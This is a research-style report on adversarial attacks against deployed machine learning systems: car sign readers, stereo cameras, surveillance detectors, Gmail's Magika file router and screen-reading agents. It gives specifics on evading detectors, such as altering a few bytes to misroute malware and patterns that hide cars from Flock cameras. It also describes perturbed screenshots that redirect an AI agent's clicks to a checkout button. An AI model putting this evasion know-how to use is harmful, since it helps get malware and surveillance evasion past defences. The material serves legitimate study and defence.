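A query attack needs a way to submit inputs and see at least part of the response. The attacker changes the input slightly, checks whether the model's scores have moved in the right direction, and repeats. The simplest version estimates the gradient one input number at a time:

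∂L/∂x_i ≈ [L(x + h·e_i) − L(x)] / h

Here L is the loss, which the attacker calculates from the returned confidence scores, and h·e_i is a small change to number i alone. Estimating one gradient takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,529 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Better methods need far fewer, but Grosse and colleagues found that research on query attacks still assumed more queries than products usually allow.

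Products can also give attackers less informative answers. Facebook's spam detection system, which Apruzzese and colleagues described in a 2023 talk, combines machine learning with other techniques in several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale. The final result depends on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer may not be able to tell which change to a message affected it.

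Query limits are less useful against attackers who know the subject, because a limit low enough to prevent gradient estimation may still be much too high to stop them. The attack in *Raze to the ground* (2023) defeated leading research detectors of phishing pages with 30 queries each time, by choosing among edits that don't change how a page looks or works. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

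In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an input on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and needs to submit it to the target only once. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this the most realistic approach, because a company can hide its model's parameters and limit queries but still has to accept inputs.

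Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks across 181 image models, both defended and undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended surrogates (the stand-in models an attacker uses to develop adversarial examples) lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended models, even the least effective defended surrogate lowered accuracy more than the undefended ones did, though by less than 5 points. An attacker can therefore benefit from knowing whether a product has a defence, and the researchers conclude that a company may be safer if it doesn't disclose this information.

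Their attackers had surrogates trained on the same public image collections as the targets, an advantage that someone attacking a bank's private fraud model would lack. Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Richards and colleagues in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

### When a person is looking

A perturbation needs to be inconspicuous if a person also sees the input and might interfere. That is a weaker condition than being invisible, because the person seldom has the original for comparison. Gilmer and colleagues describe five levels of constraint:

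| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | A disguise worn past security guards |
| Content-constrained | Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam or malware |
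| Unconstrained | Anything at all | A mask used to unlock a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with an indistinguishable change, and found none. Less visible changes may go undetected for longer and are easier to deny, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually try a visible one.

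The people who see the input may be on the attacker's side. Viewers of a pirated fight will accept heavy cropping, or a recording of a television screen, as long as they can follow the action. Security guards oppose the attacker, but if they don't know every face on a banned list, a disguise only has to look like a real face.

With malware, no person needs to approve the input. Nasr and colleagues give two reasons for limiting changes to an image: a person decides the correct label, and often sees the same image as the model. Neither applies to a malicious file, which remains malicious as long as it still does its damage. The attacker can change 1,000 bytes as freely as 10, and changes inside a web page's hidden comments don't affect what a visitor sees. They still count the changed bytes to measure difficulty and compare defences, because evasion generally gets easier as the attacker changes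 more of a file.

### Small changes, patches and physical objects

A norm limit is a suitable way to model an attacker who can set every pixel exactly, but it poorly predicts what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most pictures it is a large perturbation under all the usual norms.

An attacker using a patch can change pixels completely, but only in one area, as with the moth on the STOP sign. A physical patch also has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) found that physical attacks on video were unstable. In some frames the model came close to the answer the attacker wanted, and in others the effect disappeared. Projecting a false sign onto a road needs no patch, but it takes a particular set-up or expensive equipment. An attacker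 with direct digital access can replace the whole picture.

Resistance to small changes may not help against these other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time nobody had broken within the usual ℓ∞ budget. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they freely changed the background outside each digit's immediate surroundings. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network. The median number of attempts before an error was six.

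### What an attack costs

Evtimov and colleagues recommend judging a defence by its "work factor", the computer-security term for the effort an attack demands. Researchers seldom measure it. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the papers gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. The number of queries is a poor substitute for human effort. In the phishing contest, the winning team used the fewest queries but submitted its solution last, and the third-placed team submitted first.

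Defences cost money too, and often some accuracy. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust model that is less accurate by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only at its usual error rate. If every error costs the same, the two models are equally good when

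z = pA

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even before counting the extra cost of training it.

However, the result is very sensitive to the cost of an attack. If an error under attack costs c_a and an ordinary error costs c_n, the same assumptions give

z = p·c_a·A / [(1 − p)·c_n + p·c_a]

If an error under attack costs ten times as much, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises from 0.95 to 8.7 percentage points. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money to a country that won't help recover it. The share of attacks can also change, since criminals are likely to repeat a method that works.

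### Does the standard test fit real products?

Much research on defences assumes that the attacker starts with a randomly chosen input and can make any perturbation within a norm limit. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers and argued that they lacked a convincing security purpose. Many of the papers used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. But the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. An attacker could also submit unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake, and a defence that lowers accuracy on those inputs makes this easier.

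Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing deployed systems that had millions of users. The researchers had full access to the software. They judged that most relevant attackers can't make tiny, precise changes to a model's inputs and have no reason to limit themselves to such changes. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the code that combined the outputs of several models. Even with full knowledge of a system, they seldom got an attack to work on the first attempt.

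*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection for network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of hacking in network traffic. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and aren't meant to query it. Traffic features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust each one freely.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no case of adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI. They then examined phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain, about 9,000 of them in July 2022 alone. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)." A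 successful gradient attack could have made the detector confident that a page was safe, and that page would not have been among those they examined.

One argument for small-norm tests is that they set a minimum standard. If an attacker can make large changes as well as small ones, a model's accuracy under attack can't be higher than its accuracy against the small changes alone. A model that fails the test is therefore vulnerable to this attacker too, but one that passes may still fail against larger changes. The argument works well for an attacker who uploads a file and controls every number in it. It is less convincing for someone putting a sticker on a road sign, because a camera may not reproduce a change of 8/255. An attacker without the model's parameters may also be unable to find the errors that a white-box test finds.

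Small-norm tests are also useful for science, and the experiments on non-robust features and superposition depended on them. Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, describe the norm-bounded problem as a toy problem meant to be easy to score, in the hope that its solutions would work elsewhere. By 2018 they saw little sign of that. Goodfellow nevertheless defended such work as basic research. He also disagreed with his co-authors about which errors matter, arguing that even very rare errors are dangerous if attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models.

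Some products fit the research assumptions at least partly. Magika's parameters were public, and a sender controls every byte of an attachment. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models, but make an exception for software that attackers can take apart and for models exposed by a breach. The objection to the research assumptions is strongest for cameras and for systems with several layers of checks, where a small-norm test measures resistance to attacks that an attacker would probably never try.

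### What practitioners report

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, asking mainly about access to their data and models. The conditions for all six attacks they studied, including adversarial examples, occurred in practice. Companies generally either let outsiders query the model and see its outputs, or allowed neither. Respondents who knew more about AI security didn't report different levels of access.

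The survey also found that industrial datasets often have fewer features than the ones researchers use. Small changes have a larger combined effect when there are more inputs, so results from photographs may overstate how easily tiny changes can fool a model that reads a short loan application. The survey was anonymous, and Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, personal contacts and online communities, so they may not represent the whole industry.

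Other studies suggest that many organisations are poorly prepared. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models. Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) found that only six of the 28 companies they studied were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed people at small companies and found that they often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems.

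*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students. Among the professionals, concern about attacks on models was associated with education and work experience in security (p = 0.017 and 0.035), but not clearly with those in machine learning (p = 0.101 and 0.056). With only 12 people, the differences between the security and machine-learning results are too small to support a firm conclusion. Of the eight professionals who said which attack on neural networks seemed most likely to them, five chose poisoned training data, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering.

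The students instead tried two hacking exercises, designed around poisoning, and answered questions about them. The study therefore can't show whether industry or academia is more worried about adversarial examples. It does suggest a possible reason for low concern in industry, since people trained only in machine learning may not think about attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues argue instead that practitioners give defences against adversarial examples low priority because they see attackers succeeding with simpler methods. Both explanations could be true, and the surveys don't show which is.

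### Four deployments compared

The same perturbation can be a serious threat to one product and irrelevant to another, depending largely on what the attacker can access. In medical imaging, Raff and colleagues argue that an intruder who wants to change a diagnosis would find it easier to alter the patient's record than to alter a scan undetected. Their argument is weaker if the attacker is authorized to supply the scan, as a dishonest clinic might be when an insurer's model checks its claims.

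A screen-reading agent is a program that takes screenshots as input and then clicks or types for its user. Anyone who can place a picture on a page the agent visits can supply part of that input, and the user may not be watching. The table gives a plausible attacker for each deployment.

| Deployment | Attacker and goal | Access | Constraint on the input | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
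| Road-sign reader in a car | A saboteur who wants cars to misread a sign | Can reach the sign, but usually not the model or its outputs | Must work through a moving camera in changing light | Drivers and road crews, if the sign looks odd |
| Mail filter | A sender of spam or malware | Can send any message and test it on their own account; some models are public | Spam must remain readable; malware must still run | The recipient of spam; perhaps nobody with malware until it does damage |
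| Medical image classifier | An intruder who wants to change a diagnosis, or a clinic that wants a claim approved | An intruder must reach the stored scans; a clinic supplies its own | Must pass as a genuine scan of that patient | A radiologist, or a doctor who orders another test |
| Screen-reading agent | A website owner or advertiser who wants the agent to take a harmful action | Controls part of the screen; may be able to test on their own copy of the agent | Must survive the screenshot; must look normal only if someone is watching | The user, if watching; otherwise perhaps nobody until the action takes effect |

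## What attacks have done to products in use

Researchers have used adversarial examples to fool a commercial car and Gmail's malware checks, but there is very little evidence that anyone has used one to cause harm. Apruzzese and colleagues found no such cases in the AI Incident Database, and in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues wrote that very few real adversaries had used gradient-based attacks to do specific harm to a production system.

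Few attacks would be recorded even if they were common, because some leave no trace. A person whose computer is infected by an email attachment can't tell whether the sender computed a perturbation to evade the malware filter or evaded it by luck. Stickers on a road sign are easier to discover because they are still there after a crash. The lack of recorded cases is therefore stronger evidence that attacks are rare on road signs than that they are rare in email.

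Demonstrations are much more common, but few include a complete product. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier studies that fooled sign-reading models with printed stickers or posters. Only two tried an attack on a commercial car, and each used only one model of car.

### Road signs and four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which car produced which result. Two could recognise STOP signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, including one car that could recognise both. This gave five pairs of car and sign to attack.

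The team tested hiding attacks, which use stickers on a real sign to stop a car from recognising it. They chose three published methods that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each attack on two public object detectors. With five pairs of car and sign, this made 30 combinations.

They drove towards the sign three times for each combination, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would need it, which is before passing a STOP sign or on passing a speed-limit sign.

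The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run, and the other two worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

| Attack method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
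| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The method with the best published results never worked, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car, whose model they didn't name. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had released the code. Their versions performed about as well as the published ones or better on the original research models, so the failures probably weren't due to poor copying.

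The figures of 6.67% and 51.6% measure different things, however, because earlier researchers generally counted the video frames in which a model missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted complete drives. The drop therefore reflects both a stricter test and a different target.

The 6.67% average also combines very different results for different cars. The only successes were two of the six attacks on one car's STOP-sign detection, and both worked every time. An owner of that car would care more about this result than about the average. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer, but could only guess why this car was more vulnerable than the research models.

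### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues noticed that the cars didn't display each detection immediately. A new speed limit, for instance, appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign. To find out how long a car stored a detection, they parked it, put a sign in view for one or three seconds, and then removed the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars responded in every trial as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

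A car with this kind of memory needs to detect a sign only once. A hiding attack must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. An appearing attack, which uses a poster to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, has to work at only one of them. If there are m such moments, and success at one doesn't affect success at another, then

P(hiding attack succeeds) = p^m

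P(appearing attack succeeds) = 1 − (1 − q)^m

where p and q are the chances of success at a single moment. Suppose that m is 20. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall in only 12% of cases, because 0.9^20 is about 0.12. An appearing attack that works just 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in 88% of cases.

Twenty moments is a plausible number for the rooftop test. If a car can first detect a sign at 45 metres, it takes about 20 seconds to reach the sign at 5 mph, and one second was long enough for three of the cars to store a detection. At 30 mph the approach takes a little over three seconds, or about three moments, which is within the two to five that Wang and colleagues assume for normal speeds. With three moments instead of 20, the hiding attack would succeed in 73% of cases and the appearing attack in 27%. The slow driving, which was necessary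 for safety, may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

Successive views of a sign also look alike, so the moments are not independent. If an attack had the same result at every moment of a drive, the overall success rates would be 90% and 10%, the same as for a car with no memory. The real rates are probably between these and the ones the formulas give.

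Wang and colleagues then used a version of the formulas to re-examine the three hiding attacks. They filmed printed signs outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres and fed the video to research models to which the attacker had full access. The RP2 attack hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over all distances, but only an estimated 6.6% with the memory included, because the car would nearly always detect the sign as it got closer. When the team tried the three attacks on models other than the ones used to compute them, the average success rate was 39.1% by frame and 12.6% with the memory included.

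The same calculation can reverse the ranking of two attacks. One of the earlier papers proposed a hiding attack and an appearing attack. When success was counted by frame and the attacker had full access to the model, the hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as the appearing attack. When the calculation included the memory, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%.

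Memory of earlier detections can't be the only reason the attacks on real cars failed. The one car that didn't store detections still recognised the STOP sign under all six attacks, and the two successful attacks were against a car that did store them. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, and their results don't support a stronger claim. The commercial cars' sign detectors may also have differed too much from the public ones for the attacks to transfer.

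The low success rate doesn't cover appearing attacks, the type that a memory makes easier, because the team didn't try them on the four cars. The team also didn't test attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another, like the moth on the STOP sign. The outcome of those attacks would depend on whether a car lets a later detection replace an earlier one.

In the successful attacks, the only consequence was a missing icon on the car's display. A driver watching the road could still have seen the STOP sign. The study didn't measure whether drivers would notice the missing icon, or whether a car that brakes by itself would have failed to stop.

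### Cameras that judge distance

Some vehicles, drones and robots use a pair of cameras to estimate how far away things are. The software finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift, d, gives the distance Z:

Z = f × B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. With an invented but realistic focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a shift of 12 pixels means the object is 10 metres away.

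A repeating pattern makes it hard to tell which points in two images match. If an object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one image with a neighbouring stripe in the other. It would then measure a 12-pixel shift as 8 or 16 pixels, and estimate a distance of 10 metres as 15 or 7.5 metres.

According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers there and at two universities in Japan projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern could cause this error if it was in the right place. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI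 models.

The team tested the attack in simulations and on a real vehicle at a controlled test site. The university's announcement gives no success rates, so it's unclear how reliable the attack is. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that regularly spaced objects such as fence bars can cause the same error. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix the weakness even if nobody attacks a car this way. The researchers' fix for conventional algorithms detects repeating patterns and stops the software from choosing the wrong match.

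*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a printed texture, computed for specific models, that covers an object and makes it blend into the background when software estimates depth from paired cameras. The attack worked in simulation and on real recordings. When the researchers tested the texture against a complete set of driving software, the software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

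An attacker with access to the camera itself can also mark its cover. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers marked one of the two covers of a commercial stereo camera. This shifted its distance estimate even though the other cover was clean, because the camera combines both images into a single estimate. In daytime tests, two countermeasures left roughly 30% to 45% of the error.

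### Hiding from surveillance cameras

Clothes and car wraps with patterns that hide people or vehicles from detection software are the clearest case of adversarial examples reaching ordinary buyers. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that by 4 September 2026, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 to a crowdfunding campaign for T-shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters with such patterns. The project, noRecognition, belongs to Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City who wants people to be able to avoid automated tracking. The project's customers are attackers from a camera operator's point of view, though their aim is privacy.

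*Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (Thys, 2019) describes a printed patch designed to hide a person from a detector. This was harder than attacking stop signs because people vary much more in appearance. An adversarial T-shirt reported by Biometric Update in 2020 hid its wearers 52% to 63% of the time, depending on how its makers had trained the pattern. The sweatshirts described in Halfacree's *This Real-Life "Invisibility Cloak" Hides You From Person-Detecting Machine Learning Models* hid their wearers about half the time.

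Swearingen's system generates a pattern, tests it against detection models and adjusts it. TechSpot reports that he has run about 31 million tests. One of the models was a file he took from a camera made by Flock Safety, whose products identify passing vehicles for police forces and local communities in the United States. An attacker who has the real model does not have to rely on a pattern transferring from another model, which was one of the main difficulties for Wang and colleagues' attacks.

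In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen demonstrated a pattern by wrapping a 2009 Toyota Yaris in it and driving past a live Flock camera. The camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing, according to Bitdefender. Swearingen said the wheels had been a problem.

This result is striking, but the evidence for it is weak. Centrum.cz's Czech news article *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that the only public evidence from physical tests is one test on one Flock camera, without an independent audit, raw logs or a complete video. One missed car also means little unless we know how often the camera misses ordinary ones. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read number plates correctly only 29% of the time.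 Reading a plate is a different task from detecting a car, but the figure shows why the demonstration needed repeated runs with and without the wrap.

There are more numbers for the clothing, though they come from simulations. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hobbyist's summary of the project's research, reports that patterns covering the whole garment prevented detection in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%) against a person detector taken from deployed cameras, and 90% of the time against a standard public detector. The project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, because clothing can hinder detection just by covering the body. More casual demonstrations lack that control. When a 404 Media reporter held up a different camouflage shirt, the software's "PERSON" label vanished, but a shirt held in front of someone also hides part of their body.

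Simulated clothes don't behave quite like real ones, which fold and stretch as the wearer walks, and a distant camera loses the fine detail of a pattern. In June 2026, Project noRecognition still aimed to test printed fabric on physical cameras, according to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026). Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, describes the project's results as promising but sees "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". The problem extends beyond clothing. Di, Cai and colleagues, in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, point out that most physical tests of adversarial camouflage have used scale models.

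A wearer also has to stay undetected the whole time they are in view. If a pattern works in 61.7% of views and a camera records five independent views, the wearer avoids detection in all five only 9% of the time. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so the actual rate should be higher, but a system that needs only one clear view still has the same advantage as a car that stores its detections.

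Buyers can't easily find out whether a garment works. No single pattern yet fools all 11 models in the project's tests, and people on the street seldom know which model a camera runs. Operators can also retrain their software on any pattern they obtain, so Fast Company Middle East reports that Swearingen keeps his strongest designs off the internet. Like other users in this field, the wearer relies on the behaviour of a model they can't inspect, but the wearer wants the model to make an error and may be harmed by a correct detection.

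### Attacks through sound

Researchers attacked voice assistants in the physical world before most of this work on cars and clothes. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues played distorted commands that phones obeyed, although many listeners couldn't understand some of them. In 2018, Yakura and Sakuma played adversarial sounds through a loudspeaker and made a research speech recogniser transcribe phrases they chose. Attacks played through the air have to work despite echoes and background noise.

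DolphinAttack (2017) used ultrasound to send spoken commands to assistants such as Siri and Alexa. People couldn't hear the commands, but the microphones' electronics turned them back into ordinary speech signals, which the speech model transcribed correctly. The attack exploited a weakness in the hardware, so it was not an adversarial example in the strict sense, and a more robust model would not have stopped it.

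### Gmail's file-type router

An email attachment arrives exactly as sent, so the attacker doesn't have to account for lighting or echoes. The best-documented attack on a digital product is in the study of Gmail by Nasr and colleagues, which also covers the repair.

Gmail scans attachments in stages because its most advanced malware scanners are too slow to run on everything. A fast check first looks for known malware. Magika and other classifiers then identify the file's type, which determines which specialised scanner it goes to. If an attacker tricks Magika into misidentifying a malicious PDF, the file may bypass the PDF scanner and go to one that isn't designed to detect PDF malware.

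Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues could fool it 90% of the time by changing five bytes, if the altered file did not have to open. They then limited themselves to changes that kept the file valid, such as edits to comments or to the names of files inside an archive. Across seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP, changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, was enough to fool it 90% of the time. With more changes, they succeeded every time.

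The 90% success rate is against Magika alone, not against Gmail. To show that the attack could get through the whole system, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect, so that the first check would miss it. They also had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The altered file then reached a second account they controlled.

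This attack was a proof of concept. Some computers can't open the file without a ".pdf" ending, although the researchers showed that Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, opened it correctly. On other systems, an attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename the file, which could make the victim suspicious.

Google permitted the tests and helped deploy a defence. The simplest repair would have been to retrain Magika and keep the new parameters secret. An attacker who trained one similar model could then fool the secret one only 35% of the time by changing 10 bytes, but training more models brought the success rate back up. The defence Google adopted also scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model processes them. An attacker can train copies of the model but has to guess the key, so changes that fool the copies mostly fail on the real one. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond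 per file.

Against this defence, an attacker who trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The drop from 90% is large, but the earlier attacker had the exact parameters of the production model and this one did not. Nasr and colleagues say an attacker who obtained the new model and its key could still succeed. Their defence mostly removes the advantage attackers gained from Magika's publication, without making the model itself robust.

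An attacker also isn't limited to changing fifty bytes. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes in or near the parts that Magika reads, and large numbers of changes, even random ones, could fool the defended model. An attacker can also try more than once. If each altered file has a 20% chance of being misrouted and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through the router is 67%. The researchers aimed only to make the router hard enough to attack that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

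Removing Magika might not have made Gmail safer. According to Google, Magika identified file types better than the earlier rules and allowed specialised scanners to check 11% more files. A component that a skilled attacker can fool may still reduce total harm if most senders of malware never try to fool it.

### Screenshots that move an agent's click

Screen-reading agents give attackers another opening because a single wrong output can immediately become an action. Many of these agents rely on a model that takes a screenshot and an instruction, such as "change the quantity", and outputs the coordinates to click. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) altered screenshots so that two such models chose the wrong place to click. In one example, a change that was small at every pixel moved the click from an online shop's quantity field to its checkout button.

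The models in the study write each coordinate as text, one digit at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A three-digit coordinate is then

c = 100·d_1 + 10·d_2 + d_3

Ran and Zhao's attack gives more weight to the coordinate digits that move a click furthest, whereas earlier attacks weighted all the digits equally. Changing the first digit of 950 from 9 to 8 moves the click by a tenth of the screen, but changing the last digit by one moves it by a thousandth.

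Ran and Zhao needed one method to make the model miss the right button and another to make it hit a chosen target. To make it miss, they calculated an average coordinate from the probabilities the model gave to each digit, and pushed that average as far from the button as they could. This doesn't work well for hitting a chosen target. For example, an attacker might want the first digit to be 5. If the model gives a probability of 0.48 to the digit 1, 0.16 to 8 and 0.36 to 9, the average is exactly 5, but the model will write 1, the most probable digit. For targeted attacks, they therefore raised the probability of each target digit directly.

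They tested OS-Atlas and UGround, two openly available models, on tasks from desktop, web and mobile screens. They attacked only the tasks the models had got right on the original screenshots. Each range in the table covers both models.

| Test condition | Click missed the right element | Click hit the attacker's chosen element |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model, budget of 16/255 | 73–75% | 45–63% |
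| Full access to the model, budget of 4/255 | 54–55% | 25–35% |
| Attack computed on the other model | 17–39% | 3–9% |
| Screenshot compressed or blurred after the attack | 13–21% | 2–5% |

The first two rows show how fragile these models are when the attacker knows everything about them. More than half of the clicks missed even at 4/255, which is half the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The targeted attack nearly always failed in the third row, which is closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial agent with secret parameters. Ran and Zhao tested only these two open models, so their results don't show how current closed models would respond, but the poor transfer between the two gives little reason to expect the same images to work on a third.

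Compressing or blurring the screenshot removed most of the attacks' effect but lowered accuracy on unaltered screenshots by up to 5 percentage points. However, Ran and Zhao didn't allow for either step when they computed the attacks, and an attacker who expected one could try to design a perturbation that still works afterward.

The attack also assumes more control than a website owner normally has, because it can change any pixel in the screenshot, including the browser's own buttons. Ran and Zhao computed each perturbation for one screenshot and one instruction. A website owner would have to predict both, or find a pattern that works across many visitors' screens and instructions.

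If an attack worked on a deployed agent, the damage would depend on what the click did. A click on the checkout button might only open a page that asks for confirmation, or it might complete a purchase with a stored card. Ran and Zhao did all their experiments offline and recorded where the clicks landed, so they didn't measure what an agent would have done next. An agent that takes a new screenshot after every click might detect that it was on the wrong page and go back, unless the attacker had altered that page too.

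## Training and certifying models to resist small changes

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs.

### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as possible to each input. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as

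min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here S contains every perturbation within the budget, and E is the average over training images x with labels y. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's. Training works on them in turn:

1. It takes a batch of labelled images, typically one or two thousand.
2. It runs PGD on each image, against the network as it currently stands. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
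3. It computes the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. It adjusts the parameters to lower that loss, then returns to step 1 with a new batch.

Training has to compute new perturbations each time the network changes, because the old ones may no longer fool it. PGD only approximates the maximum loss, so a network can do well against every attack used in training and still make errors on other perturbations within the budget.

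In the earlier example of cats and dogs, if the attacker can shift the faint texture during training, the texture becomes misleading and the network has to rely on ear shape, which predicts the animal less well. This makes the network harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

A popular variant called TRADES lets the developer adjust this trade-off. Its loss has one term for accuracy on the original image and another for how far the attack moves the network's output:

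loss = L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

KL measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities. A higher β should increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy, but it doesn't always do both. Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 for one CIFAR-10 network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 71%.

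### The computing bill

Every attack step needs its own gradient, so a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Robust training also needs far more images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but their best network trained on 500 million samples, mostly from an image generator. Training this network, which only sorts small images into ten classes, took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training a 7-billion-parameter Llama language model took about 4 × 10^22, only some 40 times as many.

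Training on extra, generated images can greatly improve accuracy, both on clean images and under attack. When Wu and colleagues trained a network on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, it scored 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every original one, it scored 94.4% and 73.8%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that learning a robust classifier takes more data than learning an accurate one.

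Developers can avoid some of the computation in adversarial training by starting with smaller images and simpler attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, first trained on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In one test, halving the width and height of the images in the long first stage cut that stage's computation by 75%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2 points. The reduced computation let them train a billion-parameter network on a collection of more than a billion web images.

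### How testers measure robustness

Researchers once chose their own attacks to test their own defences, and a weak attack made a defence look strong. Most now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described as the standard tool in September 2026. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its parts:

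- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and raises the ordinary training loss;
- a second version that aims for particular wrong labels, with a loss that stays the same if the network multiplies all its raw scores by a constant;
- FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the answer changes;
- Square Attack, which alters random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help.

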